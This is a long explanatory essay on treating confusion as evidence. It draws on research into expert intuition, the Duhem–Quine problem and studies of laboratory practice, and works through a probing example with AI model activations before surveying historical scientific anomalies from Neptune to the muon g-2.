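If the feeling depends on what a person knows, it should be more reliable in experts than in beginners, at least in some fields. Daniel Kahneman studied errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other experts whose intuitions work well. After several years of trying to settle their differences, they agreed in a 2009 paper on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment has to be regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens, and the expert needs long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Nurses who care for premature babies can learn to recognise an infection before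 tests confirm it. Stock pickers get plenty of practice, but the cues they can see predict too little. Kahneman and Klein also warned that the strength of a hunch is a poor guide to its accuracy, because people can feel sure even when the cues predict little.

Software debugging meets both conditions fairly well. Programs behave regularly, and a programmer who thinks something is odd can often check within minutes. Mathematics is regular too, though feedback takes longer. One commenter on the chatroom post thought only thoroughly trained feelings deserve trust, and gave the example of a veteran mathematician who senses at a glance that a proof is wrong.

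An AI researcher who runs many small experiments gets quick feedback on some of her hunches, but a mistake in the code may only make a model slightly worse, without causing an error message. She then never learns that she missed something, and her feelings go uncorrected. In nutrition, macroeconomics and much of history, decisive feedback may take decades or never come.

Judging the feeling's reliability by field is too coarse, because the same person can have trained feelings about one part of her work and untrained feelings about another. An economist who has checked thousands of spreadsheets should probably take it seriously when a column of figures looks wrong to her. Her unease about a forecast of next year's growth deserves less weight, because she has seen far fewer forecasts succeed or fail, and conditions kept changing.

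### Remembering the hunches that came true

Most people judge how reliable their feelings are from memory. An early comment on the chatroom post objected that people tend to remember when they ignored a feeling that proved correct and forget when the feeling was wrong. The commenter added that some people always expect the worst, and that an occasional success strengthens their faith in their intuition more than each failure weakens it.

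Remembering correct hunches more often than wrong ones could seriously distort a person's view of her own reliability. Suppose a researcher's confusion is right 31% of the time, and she remembers 90% of the times it was right but only 20% of the times it was wrong. It will then have been right in about 67% of the cases she remembers.

The chatroom story is the kind of case the commenter had in mind, because Yudkowsky ignored a feeling that turned out to be correct. But he learned this only because the stranger came back. Most people who tell a false story online never return to admit it, so many justified doubts are never confirmed. Selective memory can make the feeling seem more reliable than it is, while missing feedback hides some of the times it was right.

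Another commenter raised a similar problem about the memories that misled Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky recalled that doctors had always been right when they stayed calm about his symptoms, but he would not have lived to report a fatal mistake. He replied that he would have noticed if his friend had had a stroke, and that people would be more likely to repeat such a story than one in which nothing happened. That may be true, but then the stories people hear would also be a biased sample.

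By contrast, the LessWrong user with the phone counter reported that none of about 150 counted confusions had turned out to be unimportant. One reader concluded that there is no such thing as an irrelevant confusion. Taken literally, the report implies that this user's confusion was an extremely reliable signal. Even if each confusion had a 98% chance of being important, there would be only about a 5% chance that all 150 were.

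There are more ordinary explanations. The user's strict counting rule excluded many false alarms, and the early commenter's objection applies to the many cases the user never wrote down. "Important" may also have meant "worth having thought about", which is an easier standard to meet than "revealed a mistake".

A person could estimate how reliable her own confusion is by keeping a log. Each time a result confuses her, she writes down what seems wrong, how strong the feeling is, and a date by which she will have checked. She does this before investigating so that she can't later redefine a false alarm as a vague curiosity. When the date comes, she records whether she found an error in her own model, an error in the result or report, no error, or no answer. The unanswered cases need their own count because leaving them out would skew the log towards the confusions that were easiest to resolve.

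That would tell her how often her confusion points to a real flaw, but not how many flaws she misses. To find out, she also has to check a random sample of the results that didn't confuse her. Suppose she gets 200 results in a year. Forty confuse her, and she finds real flaws in 12 of them, or 30%. She checks 40 of the other 160 and finds flaws in 2, or 5%, which suggests that about 8 of the 160 are flawed. Of about 20 flawed results in total, 12 confused her, a hit rate of 60%. Of about 180 sound results, 28 confused her, a false-alarm rate of 16%.

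A year of this would still give only rough figures. The 95% interval for the 30% runs from about 18% to 45%, and for the 5% from about 1% to 17%. She also needs to check both groups equally thoroughly. If she spends a day on each confusing result and ten minutes on each of the others, she will find more flaws in the first group even if confusion doesn't predict flaws. Ideally, a colleague would do the checking without knowing which results had confused her.

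A researcher who records how strong her confusion was each time, and whether her model turned out to be wrong, can check whether strong feelings are right more often than faint ones. If she also records how she slept and how well she knew the subject, she may find that most of her false alarms come from a few situations, such as reading papers outside her field, and can give her confusion less weight there.

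## Finding out what the confusion is about

A log can show a researcher how often her confusion points to a flaw. She still has to find each flaw, and the feeling alone seldom shows her where to look.

### Four possible causes

A confused person's model may be wrong, as Yudkowsky's was when he knew about strokes but not migraines. She may lack a fact, such as that the ambulance crew had been called to a bad crash, in which case her general model can stay as it is. The observation or report may be faulty, as when the stranger in the chatroom made up his story. Or the question may be ill-posed, as many people think the question about mirrors is.

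These causes can overlap. The students at the radiator did not know that the teacher had turned the plate, so they also relied on a false auxiliary assumption, a background assumption they needed to draw a prediction from their physics. The practical difference is whether the person has to change a general belief, a detail of the case, the record of what happened, or the question.

People can have the same reaction whether their expectation is wrong or what they are seeing is. The Transmitter's *In memoriam* (2026), an obituary of the psychologist Kevin Dunbar, describes a pilot brain-imaging study in which he and his colleagues showed people videos of moving objects. A brain region that detects conflicts between expectation and reality responded to physically impossible motion in physics students and to correct motion in other students. Both groups had presumably detected a mismatch, but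 the physics students were right to reject what they saw, while the others needed to correct their idea of how things move.

### What a failed prediction refutes

In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment in physics can never refute a hypothesis in isolation. To get a prediction, a physicist combines the hypothesis with many other assumptions, including those about how the instruments work. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the failure doesn't show which.

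One of Pierre Duhem's examples concerns polarised light, whose waves vibrate in a single direction. Franz Neumann had a theory about what that direction was. Otto Wiener worked out that if Neumann was right, a polarised beam reflected from glass at a certain angle should interfere with the incoming beam and produce light and dark bands. He found no bands on his photographic plate and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the brightness of light depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that one could keep Neumann's theory by measuring brightness by potential energy instead.

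The philosopher Gillies sets out the logic for planetary astronomy. Let T be Newton's theory, A the auxiliary assumptions about the sun and planets, and O the predicted observation:

If T and A are both true, then O.
O is false.
So T and A are not both true.

Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who later extended the point from physics to all knowledge. Urbain Le Verrier twice assumed that the fault lay outside Newton's theory and proposed an unseen planet, but only the first, Neptune, existed (Gershman, 2019).

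The philosopher Larry Laudan replied that the dramatic versions of the thesis are false and the true ones are harmless, according to an introduction printed with Duhem's chapter. A scientist whose prediction fails can logically blame any of her assumptions, but she may have good reason to trust some more than others. Suppose she is 90% sure of a theory and 60% sure that her instrument works, and that these are independent. If both are sound, the prediction is certain to succeed; otherwise it fails half the time. By Bayes' rule, a failure should lower her confidence in the theory only to 78%, but her confidence in the instrument to 13%.

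She can use this calculation to decide what to blame only if the starting figures of 90% and 60% were reasonable. *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) argues that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against people who think the problem has no solution, and proposes a different one. A researcher with a puzzling result can often avoid the dispute by testing some of her assumptions separately.

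### A procedure

She can go through four steps:

1. State what she expected, and why.
2. State what she observed, as literally as possible.
3. List everything that has to be true for the expectation to apply to the observation.
4. Test first the link that is cheap to check and likely to have failed.

As an AI model processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether she can tell from these numbers if the sentence is true. She has 2,000 short statements about cities, half of which she made false by pairing cities with the wrong countries. She trains a simple classifier to tell true from false using only the activations for 1,600 statements, then tests it on the other 400. She expects it to get about 70% right, but it gets 97%.

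Her expectation came from an earlier test in which the AI model itself judged these statements and was right 70% of the time. She assumed that its activations would contain little knowledge beyond what its answers showed. Luck is not a plausible explanation, because with a true rate of 70%, scores on 400 statements would have a standard deviation of only 2.3 points.

For the second step, she should write "the scoring script printed 97%". "The AI model knows more than it tells us" would already assume one of the explanations. Her list of links might then read:

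- No test statement also appears in the training set.
- The AI model is the same version that scored 70%.
- The true and false statements differ only in whether they are true.
- An AI model's answers show most of what its activations contain.

The last item is her model, and the others are auxiliary assumptions. For each of the four causes, the table gives one way it could have produced the score and a test that would point to it.

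| Cause | What may have happened | Test | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The observation is faulty | Copies of training statements got into the test set | Give each distinct statement a random label, give its copies the same label, and train again | Well above 50% |
| A fact is missing | A colleague installed a better version of the AI model | Ask the AI model to judge the statements again | About 97%, not 70% |
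| The question is ill-posed | The classifier detects familiar pairings of city and country, so there is no detection of truth to explain | Try familiar falsehoods and unfamiliar truths | It labels the familiar falsehoods true and the unfamiliar truths false |
| Her model is wrong | The activations track truth better than the answers do | Try the same falsehoods and truths | It gets most of both right, and the first two tests find nothing |

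"Sydney is the capital of Australia" could serve as a familiar falsehood, since people often make that mistake. The original list can't separate truth from familiarity, because nearly every true statement on it pairs names that often occur together. If the classifier responds to familiarity, the question "Why does the AI model know which statements are true but not tell us?" has no correct answer, because it presupposes that the model has knowledge she hasn't found.

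She can order the tests by dividing each one's chance of finding the cause by the time it takes, and starting with the highest result. Suppose she thinks the cause has a 45% chance of being the copies, 10% the new version, 30% familiarity and 15% an error in her model. The random labels take half an hour, asking the AI model again takes a quarter of an hour, and writing and running the new statements takes four hours. If she runs the tests in that order and stops when she finds the cause, she can expect to spend about 2.4 hours, compared with about 4.4 in the reverse order. She doesn't have to start with the error in her model, even though it may well interest her most.

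Finding a fault doesn't always explain the whole surprise. Suppose the classifier gets every copied statement right and 70% of the rest. Copies alone could then produce a score of 97% only if 90% of the test statements were copied. If she finds that 40% were copied, she should expect a score of 82%, which leaves 15 points unexplained. She should rerun the test without the copies to see whether the score falls to 70%.

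Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who can't take a patient apart to find the disease, and contrasted both with a watchmaker, who can examine each wheel separately. The researcher with the classifier is more like the watchmaker. Her tests also have auxiliary assumptions, such as that she assigned the labels at random, but these are simpler than the assumptions she is testing. Several different tests are also unlikely to mislead her in the same way.

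### What molecular biologists do with a surprise

Dunbar observed how working scientists handle unexpected results. He spent a year in four leading US molecular biology laboratories and recorded their weekly meetings, because he had found that scientists often couldn't remember later how an idea had developed.

Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004) later analyzed 12 meetings from three laboratories in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*. The scientists had discussed 417 results from 165 experiments, and 223 of the results (53%) did not fit their predictions. They usually went on to the next experiment when a result fit, but looked for an explanation when it didn't. For 196 of the 223 unexpected results, they first blamed the method, such as an incubator at the wrong temperature. They offered a theoretical explanation for only 27.

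In interviews, the scientists said they knew how common mistakes of method were. They followed up 154 of the unexpected results, and 84 recurred. They now gave theoretical explanations for 51 of these and blamed the method for the other 33, so the share of theoretical explanations rose from 12% to 61%. Repetition was the clearest reason they took a surprise seriously.

That seems a sensible policy, since 70 of the 154 results they followed up did not recur. But some of the follow-ups used the original method, and a fault in the method can make a wrong result recur. For example, an incubator that is always too warm will produce the same error twice. A changed method or a control is a better test. According to Fugelsang and colleagues, scientists often include a "baseline" condition and a "known standard" for this purpose. The random labels in the classifier case are a baseline, because the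 researcher knows that the score should be about 50% if nothing is wrong.

A drawback of the scientists' policy is that they gave little scrutiny to results that agreed with their predictions. An incubator at the wrong temperature could also produce the result they hoped for, and they would have had no reason to check the temperature.

In *How scientists think*, Dunbar describes one of the laboratories differently. He and his student Lisa Baker examined four of its meetings, in which scientists reported 70 findings. Of these, 22 were expected, 18 were unexpected, and 30 came from exploratory experiments for which nobody had made a prediction. The scientists made little attempt to explain the unexpected findings away, and 12 of the 18 led them to propose new hypotheses. Dunbar also counted 176 exchanges among colleagues about unexpected findings and 23 about expected ones.

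The two studies are hard to reconcile completely. Dunbar and Baker chose their laboratory because it had produced many results of both kinds, so it may not have been typical. They also measured how much the scientists reasoned about a finding, and a scientist can reason at length about a faulty method.

Dunbar found that whether a surprise got attention also depended on which assumption it contradicted and how far along the project was. Early in a project, scientists paid attention to findings that conflicted with a central assumption of their field, but ignored those that conflicted only with an auxiliary hypothesis they had adopted to get an experiment working. Late in a project, they paid attention to both. This is reasonable if early experiments often fail for dull reasons, though ignoring evidence against a false auxiliary assumption in the first month can affect everything built on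 it.

Students show a similar caution. Fugelsang and colleagues told 32 participants how a red pill was supposed to work, then showed them patients who had taken either a red or a blue pill and whether each was happy afterwards. Strong evidence of an effect at first raised participants' ratings less when the theory gave no reason to expect one than when the theory was plausible. After 40 patients, that difference was no longer statistically significant. Some difference may have remained undetected with so few participants, but they did give the unexpected evidence more weight as it accumulated.

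### Questions that have no answer as asked

Repeating an experiment won't help if the question is ill-posed. The philosopher Sylvain Bromberger, who wrote about why-questions in the 1960s, pointed out that a why-question presupposes the truth of whatever it asks about. "Why does the radiator make the near side of the plate cooler?" has no correct answer, because the radiator didn't make it cooler. Bromberger also described the predicament of someone who believes a question has a right answer but sees a decisive objection to every answer she can think of. She can be in this predicament even if the question has no right answer, so being stuck doesn't show that one exists.

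A question can also leave its contrast unstated. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen discusses the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" Someone asking it may want to know why Adam ate it and not someone else, why he ate the apple and not some other fruit, or why he ate it instead of leaving it alone. Each version needs a different answer. Van Fraassen calls the set of alternatives the contrast class, and the question arises only if the stated event happened and the alternatives did not.

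The mirror puzzle does state a contrast, since it asks why mirrors swap left and right but not up and down. But it doesn't say what the image is swapped in comparison with. Suppose you stand facing a mirror on the north wall of a room, with a watch on your right wrist, which is on the east side. In the mirror the watch is also on the east side, and the head is still at the top. Only one direction has changed, because your nose points north and the nose in the mirror points south. If x measures distance to the east, y distance to the north of the glass, and z height, the mirror does this:

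(x, y, z) → (x, −y, z)

Schmidt, Gibbs and colleagues explain that a flat mirror reverses only the direction perpendicular to its surface. Your image isn't swapped left to right or top to bottom compared with you as you stand there.

The swap appears when you compare the image with a real person facing you. To face south, you would normally turn around on your feet, which reverses both east–west and north–south:

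(x, y, z) → (−x, −y, z)

Your watch would then be on the west side, while in the mirror it is on the east. The image therefore differs from the turned person in the left–right direction. But you could also face south by tipping forward until you stood on your head:

(x, y, z) → (x, −y, −z)

Now your watch would still be on the east side but your head would be at the bottom, so the image would differ from you vertically. The mirror does the same thing in both cases. People think of a left–right swap because they turn around on their feet, and perhaps because the two sides of a body look so alike that a turned person nearly matches the image.

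Anyone can test this solution with a sheet of writing. If you turn it sideways to face the mirror, the words run backwards. If you flip it over its top edge instead, they run from left to right but upside down. If you write on clear plastic and hold it up without turning it, you can read the words in the mirror normally.

Mirrors do swap left and right in one sense. If you wear a watch on your right wrist, the person in the mirror seems to wear it on the left. We use the positions of a body's head and front to decide which side is its left, so reversing only the front changes which side counts as left. Block (1974) argues that people who ask why mirrors swap left and right but not up and down rarely know which question they are asking. Mirrors don't swap left and right on some interpretations, but on others they do, and one can explain why by examining the concepts "left", "right", "up" and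 "down".

Four years earlier, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett had endorsed a solution by the writer Martin Gardner. Prospect reports that Block found four interpretations and accused both men of conflating them. He thought that mirrors really do swap left and right in two of the four. The philosopher Don Locke then replied that they do so in every relevant sense. Nobody in this dispute needed new facts about optics. Corballis likewise argues in *What Mirrors Do* that optics explains the reversal itself, while neuroscience explains how people interpret its direction.

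Yudkowsky's advice in *Righting a Wrong Question* to ask where a belief came from works well for the mirror puzzle. "Why do I think mirrors swap left and right?" has an answer: I compare the image with a person who has turned around. This also explains why the puzzle was so tempting. On Read the Sequences, he warns that proving a question meaningless may leave people just as confused as before.

But tracing a belief to its causes can be harder than he makes it look. A commenter noticed that his account of why he believes he is wearing socks skips a difficult step, which is how the brain recognises a sock from any angle, even one with holes. Someone who skips a step like that could explain a belief away without understanding it.

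"That question is confused" can also be an excuse for not answering. Before dismissing a question, a person should be able to say which presupposition is false or what contrast is missing. Neither problem applies to the question of why the sky is dark at night, though someone might dismiss it because darkness is just the absence of light, and so never find the answer. The sky really is dark, so asking "Why do I think the sky is dark?" only leads back to the dark sky. The contrast with a bright sky also makes sense. If an unchanging universe had always existed and had stars scattered through it without end, every line of sight would eventually reach a star, and the whole sky would be as bright as the surface of the sun. The sky is dark mainly because the universe has a finite age, so light from very distant stars has not had time to reach us.

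## Anomalies in the history of science

The researcher with the classifier could check for copied statements in half an hour, but scientists have spent decades on some anomalies. The causes have ranged from an unknown planet to a loose cable. The first four anomalies in the table led to discoveries. The next three came from mistakes or from something ordinary that scientists had underestimated. Physicists have mostly settled the last one.

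| Anomaly | Expected | Observed | Time to explain | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path of Uranus | The positions in tables from 1821 | Up to about 2 arcminutes away by the mid-1840s | 25 years | The planet Neptune |
| Orbit of Mercury | A turn of 532 arcseconds a century | 575 arcseconds | 56 years | Newton's theory of gravity is only approximately right |
| Weight of nitrogen | The same from air as from chemicals | 2.310 g from air, 2.299 g from chemicals | 2 years | Argon in the air |
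| Antenna noise | About 3.2 K | 6.7 K | About a year | Radiation from the early universe |
| Speed of neutrinos | 2.4 milliseconds to cover 730 km, as for light | 60 nanoseconds less | 5 months | A loose cable and a faulty clock |
| Drift of the Pioneer spacecraft | No acceleration beyond the known forces | 8.74 × 10⁻⁸ cm/s² towards the sun | 14 years from publication | Heat from the spacecraft |
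| N-rays | No change in a faint light | A slight brightening | 18 months | The observers' expectations |
| Magnetism of the muon | 0.00116591810 | 0.00116592072 | Over 20 years | Probably an error in the prediction |

An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree, and an arcsecond is a sixtieth of an arcminute. The figures for Mercury are modern ones.

### Neptune and Vulcan

In 1821 the French astronomer Alexis Bouvard could not fit a single orbit to all the recorded positions of Uranus. Some dated back as far as 1690 and came from astronomers who had taken the planet for a star. He dismissed these old sightings as inaccurate and based his tables on recent ones, but Uranus soon strayed from the tables too. Astronomers considered a resisting fluid in space, a large unseen moon, a collision with a comet, and a law of gravity that changed at great distances. Urbain Le Verrier recalculated Bouvard's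 tables and found mistakes, but correcting them did not remove the discrepancy. He then worked out where an unknown planet would have to be and wrote to Johann Galle in Berlin. Galle received the letter on 23 September 1846 and found Neptune that night, within a degree of the predicted place.

In 1859 Le Verrier reported that the point where Mercury comes closest to the sun was moving 38 arcseconds a century faster than Newton's laws predicted, a figure that later astronomers raised to 43. He could have explained this by assuming Venus was at least a tenth heavier, but then the Earth's calculated orbit would have been wrong. He proposed instead that one or more small bodies orbited inside Mercury's path. A country doctor claimed to have seen a dark spot cross the sun, Le Verrier believed him, and the supposed planet was named Vulcan. Two astronomers thought they saw it during an eclipse in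 1878, but others photographed eclipses between 1901 and 1908 and found nothing. Asaph Hall suggested changing the exponent in Newton's inverse-square law from 2 to 2.00000016, which fit Mercury's orbit but not the moon's. In 1915 Einstein calculated the missing 43 arcseconds from general relativity without adjusting any number to fit.

In 1859 nobody could have told from the size or shape of the discrepancies in the orbits of Uranus and Mercury that the first came from an undiscovered planet and the second from a flaw in Newton's theory. Le Verrier reasoned the same way about both, and his success with Neptune made Vulcan a sensible guess. The difference emerged only when astronomers looked for the planets and found Neptune but not Vulcan.

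### Argon and N-rays

Lord Rayleigh wanted to measure the densities of gases accurately. He made nitrogen by removing the oxygen from air with hot copper, then made it again by a method in which part of the nitrogen came from ammonia. The second batch was lighter by about one part in 1,000. When he changed the method so that all the nitrogen came from ammonia, the difference grew to about one part in 200.

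Rayleigh described the puzzle in *Nature* in 1892 and asked for suggestions. Hydrogen contamination could have made the chemical nitrogen too light, so he added hydrogen on purpose and found that his procedure removed it. He kept a sample for eight months to see whether its density would change, and it didn't. Nitrogen from other compounds was light too, while nitrogen from air stayed heavy when he removed the oxygen with iron instead of copper. William Ramsay then used hot magnesium to absorb the nitrogen from air, and was left with an unknown gas. Rayleigh got the same gas by repeating a 1785 experiment in which Henry Cavendish had noticed a tiny bubble of gas that did not react. The gas was argon, which makes up about 1% of the air.

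In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist in Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation that he said made faint sparks and glowing screens slightly brighter. Dozens of scientists, mostly in France, reported seeing the effect of these "N-rays", and some reported that nerves and muscles emitted them. Leading physicists in Britain and Germany saw nothing. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and, in the dark, secretly removed the prism that supposedly spread the rays into a spectrum. The observer kept reporting the rays at the same positions.

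Unlike the people in the trick-card experiment, who missed an anomaly they did not expect, Blondlot's colleagues saw one that wasn't there because they expected to. They had to judge the brightness of a barely visible light, and they usually knew what they were supposed to see. Rayleigh had expected his nitrogen samples to have the same density, and a sceptic could check the difference he found with a balance.

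### Antenna noise and fast neutrinos

In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson of Bell Laboratories were preparing a large horn-shaped antenna for radio astronomy. They added up the noise they expected from the atmosphere, the ground and the antenna itself, and measured about 3.5 K more. The excess noise was the same in every direction and season, so it did not come from New York or from our galaxy. They taped over the antenna's joints, removed two pigeons and cleaned up the droppings, but this made little difference. In 1965 they learned that physicists at Princeton were building a receiver to look for radiation left over from a hot early universe. The Princeton group then detected this radiation at less than half the wavelength Penzias and Wilson had used.

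In 1961, Edward Ohm of Bell Laboratories measured about 3 K more radio noise than expected. The excess was within his margin of error, so he had little reason to pursue it.

OPERA, a detector under a mountain in Italy, recorded neutrinos sent through the ground from the physics laboratory CERN. Neutrinos are very light particles that rarely interact with matter. In September 2011, OPERA's scientists announced that the neutrinos were arriving 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would. They had checked the result for months and asked other physicists to look for a mistake. They might have misjudged when the neutrinos left CERN, because each pulse of the beam was long, so they repeated the measurement with very short pulses. Once again, the neutrinos, 20 in all, arrived about 60 nanoseconds early.

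The OPERA team had changed the beam but kept the same timing system. That winter they found that a fibre-optic connector was not fully screwed in, which delayed a timing signal by about 73 nanoseconds. A clock running at slightly the wrong rate offset about 15 nanoseconds of that delay. Data from cosmic-ray particles that had passed through both OPERA and a neighbouring detector confirmed that OPERA's timing had been off since 2008.

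ICARUS, another detector in the same underground laboratory, had its own timing equipment. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, 2012) reports no sign that neutrinos travel faster than light. The corrected version of OPERA's paper, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2011), uses 15,223 neutrino events and finds an arrival time compatible with the speed of light. OPERA repeated the measurement with a dedicated beam in 2012 and again found no sign of neutrinos travelling faster than light (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2012, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*).

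### The Pioneer spacecraft

Pioneer 10 and 11 left for the outer solar system in the early 1970s. Their radio signals later showed that both were slowing slightly more than gravity could explain. In *Search for a Standard Explanation of the Pioneer Anomaly*, Anderson, Lau and colleagues looked first for causes on board. Heat was an obvious candidate because a spacecraft that radiates more heat in one direction gets a small push in the other. They concluded that the data did not support the thermal models then available.

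Part of the problem was too little data. The spacecraft ran on plutonium with a half-life of about 88 years, so a push from its heat should fade at a similar rate. *A Route to Understanding of the Pioneer Anomaly* noted that 11.5 years of data had given no support for heat as the cause, but that 30 years of data might reveal a drop of about 21%. Over 11.5 years the drop would have been only about 9%, which is easy to miss.

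The two Pioneer spacecraft had nearly the same design and were travelling in roughly opposite directions. *Thermal Analysis of the Pioneer Anomaly* (2008) inferred a common cause from their matching drifts. It raised the possibility of new physics but found that heat could still be the explanation.

Turyshev, Toth and colleagues (2012), in *Support for the thermal origin of the Pioneer anomaly*, built a detailed computer model of the spacecraft from design documents, along with temperatures and other readings from the flight. They estimated the push from heat with this model and, separately, from the tracking data. The two estimates did not differ significantly, and no unexplained acceleration remained. Slava Turyshev had co-written the earlier paper that found no support for heat as the cause. An imbalance of only about 63 watts in the heat radiated would be enough for a spacecraft of 241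 kg, and the plutonium gave off over 2,000 watts.

*On the possible onset of the Pioneer anomaly* (2015) averages two other thermal models, attributes only about 12% of the drift to heat, and leaves the rest unexplained. But the 2012 thermal explanation has stronger support, because Turyshev and colleagues got matching answers from the spacecraft's design and from the tracking data.

### The muon

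The muon is a short-lived, heavier relative of the electron that behaves like a tiny magnet. Its magnetic strength, g, would be exactly 2 if it were alone in empty space, but particles that briefly appear around it make g slightly larger. Physicists quote the excess as (g − 2)/2. Undiscovered particles would contribute too, so a gap between the measured and predicted values could indicate new physics.

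Experimenters at Brookhaven National Laboratory sent muons around a magnetic ring and measured how quickly their magnetic axes turned. Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues (2026) report in *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment* that the result differed from the standard prediction by more than three standard deviations for about 20 years. When Fermilab confirmed the measurement in 2021, the gap reached 4.2 standard deviations.

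Fermilab's final result came in June 2025. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team guarded against seeing what it expected. Physicists outside the team set the frequency of the detector's clock and kept it secret, and five groups analysed the data, each with its own additional hidden offset. The team learned the true frequency only after it had settled every step of the analysis.

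The experimenters also found faults in their earlier work. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) describes three corrections, one for a wrong sign, that moved the earlier results by 50 and 98 parts per billion. Both shifts were well within the published uncertainties of 460 and about 200 parts per billion. One batch of data looked out of line, so the team investigated the recording conditions. The next batch was normal, and the team kept the odd one.

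The prediction changed far more than the measurement. The most uncertain part of the prediction comes from particles affected by the strong nuclear force. In 2020 theorists estimated this part from decades of experiments in which electrons collided with their antiparticles. Lattice QCD instead calculates it from the theory of the strong force, using a grid of points in space and time. *Precision Muon Physics* (2026) gives the estimates, in units of 10⁻¹¹, as 6931 ± 40 from the collision data and 7132 ± 61 from the lattice. This 3% increase removed most of the gap between prediction and measurement, which had been about 260 in the same units.

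The first lattice calculation to suggest this, by the BMW collaboration, surprised its authors. They repeated it in 2024 with their data multiplied by random numbers they didn't know, and other groups got similar results. Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model*, adopted the lattice value for the official prediction. The gap is now 38 ± 63, or 0.6 standard deviations. Fermilab's final result would have differed from the 2020 prediction by about 5.8 standard deviations.

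Stokes and colleagues describe a newer prediction that combines lattice calculations with low-energy collision data and is within 0.5 standard deviations of the measurement. According to the German press release *Verhalten im Einklang mit Standardmodell* (2026), the prediction appeared in *Nature*.

The discrepancy has not disappeared altogether, because the lattice results now disagree with most of the collision data. Quanta Magazine titled its 2026 article on the subject *Physicists Solve a Muon Mystery. Now, Old Results Don't Add Up*. In *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD*, Beltran, Conigli and colleagues (2026) calculated a smaller, related contribution and found a gap of 4.6 standard deviations between the lattice result and the collision data when they left out one recent experiment, CMD-3.

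CMD-3's result differs from those of the earlier collision experiments. A panel of experts questioned the CMD-3 team in detail and found no mistake, and Aliberti and colleagues found no scientific grounds for discarding any of the other datasets. *The hadronic-vacuum-polarization contribution to the muon anomalous magnetic moment* (2026) mentions two possible explanations, inconsistencies in the collision experiments and new physics that affects them. The first seems more likely, since the experiments' results already conflict with one another.

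### Seven ways to respond

The psychologists Chinn and Brewer identified seven ways in which scientists and students respond to anomalous data. The historical cases contain examples of nearly all of them:

- **Ignoring the data:** chemists paid no attention to Cavendish's bubble for a century.
- **Rejecting the data:** Bouvard threw out the old sightings of Uranus.
- **Excluding the data as outside the theory's scope:** none of these cases has a clear example.
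- **Holding the data in abeyance:** most astronomers kept using Newton's theory after the search for Vulcan failed.
- **Reinterpreting the data:** Dmitri Mendeleev suggested that argon might be nitrogen with three atoms in each molecule.
- **Making a peripheral change:** Le Verrier kept Newton's theory and added a planet.
- **Changing the theory:** Einstein replaced Newton's account of gravity.

A later study, *An Empirical Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science*, added an eighth response, in which a person says they are unsure whether the data are valid. The OPERA team responded this way when it asked for help finding a mistake.

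Chinn and Brewer describe the first six of their original seven responses to anomalous data as ways of discounting the data to protect a theory. Those responses can be right, though this description may make them sound like failures. Physicists who doubted OPERA's report of faster-than-light neutrinos were right, and a peripheral change to the theory correctly explained Uranus's orbit but failed for Mercury's. The classification is useful for describing what people did, but the response alone doesn't show whether they were reasoning well.

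Brewer and Chinn (2022), in *Scientists' Responses to Anomalous Data*, use history and psychology to explain the role anomalies play when scientists change theories. Trickett, Trafton and Schunn report mixed findings from other research on famous scientists. One group of studies found that some scientists made important discoveries by attending to surprising results. Another researcher argued that Michael Faraday did well by looking for confirmation early in a project and for contrary evidence later.

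### When an anomaly becomes a crisis

The historian Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists normally work within a shared framework, which he called a paradigm, and that every paradigm has some discrepancies. Scientists usually expect to resolve these eventually, and most of the time they do. A crisis begins when many of them come to see an anomaly as more than another puzzle. Kuhn gave no single rule for when this happens, but the anomaly may contradict a basic principle, block a practical application such as reforming the calendar, or remain unsolved for a long time despite the efforts of the field's best people. During a crisis, scientists propose many competing changes to the theory and argue about its foundations.

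One of Kuhn's examples resembles the muon case. For about 60 years, calculations from Newton's theory gave only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point in its orbit closest to the Earth. Some people suggested changing the law of gravity. Around 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the law was correct and that mathematicians had applied it wrongly.

Kuhn's account fits Mercury less well. Mercury's orbit contradicted Newton's theory for over half a century, but few astronomers lost confidence in the theory. Einstein was mainly trying to make gravity consistent with his theory of relativity, and used Mercury as a test. The muon anomaly, by contrast, led physicists to propose many new particles, which is one of Kuhn's signs of crisis, but their existing theory now appears to explain it. A crisis reflects how scientists regard an anomaly, so it is at best indirect evidence that their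 theory is wrong.

### How often is a discrepancy real?

Half of the cases in the table led to discoveries, but this is no guide to how often anomalies do so in general. Writers of textbooks and popular histories choose anomalies that led to discoveries, along with a few mistakes that make good stories. Hardly anyone records the thousands of odd readings that came from a dirty lens or a copying error. Kuhn also complained that textbooks present past science as steady progress towards the current theory, which leaves out most of the wrong turns.

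In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) compared measurements of the same quantity, using 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other fields. If scientists estimated their uncertainties correctly and errors followed a bell curve, two measurements would disagree by five standard deviations about once in 1.7 million comparisons. Bailey found such disagreements up to 100,000 times as often, or in as many as about one comparison in 17. Medical researchers estimated their uncertainties about as well as physicists did.

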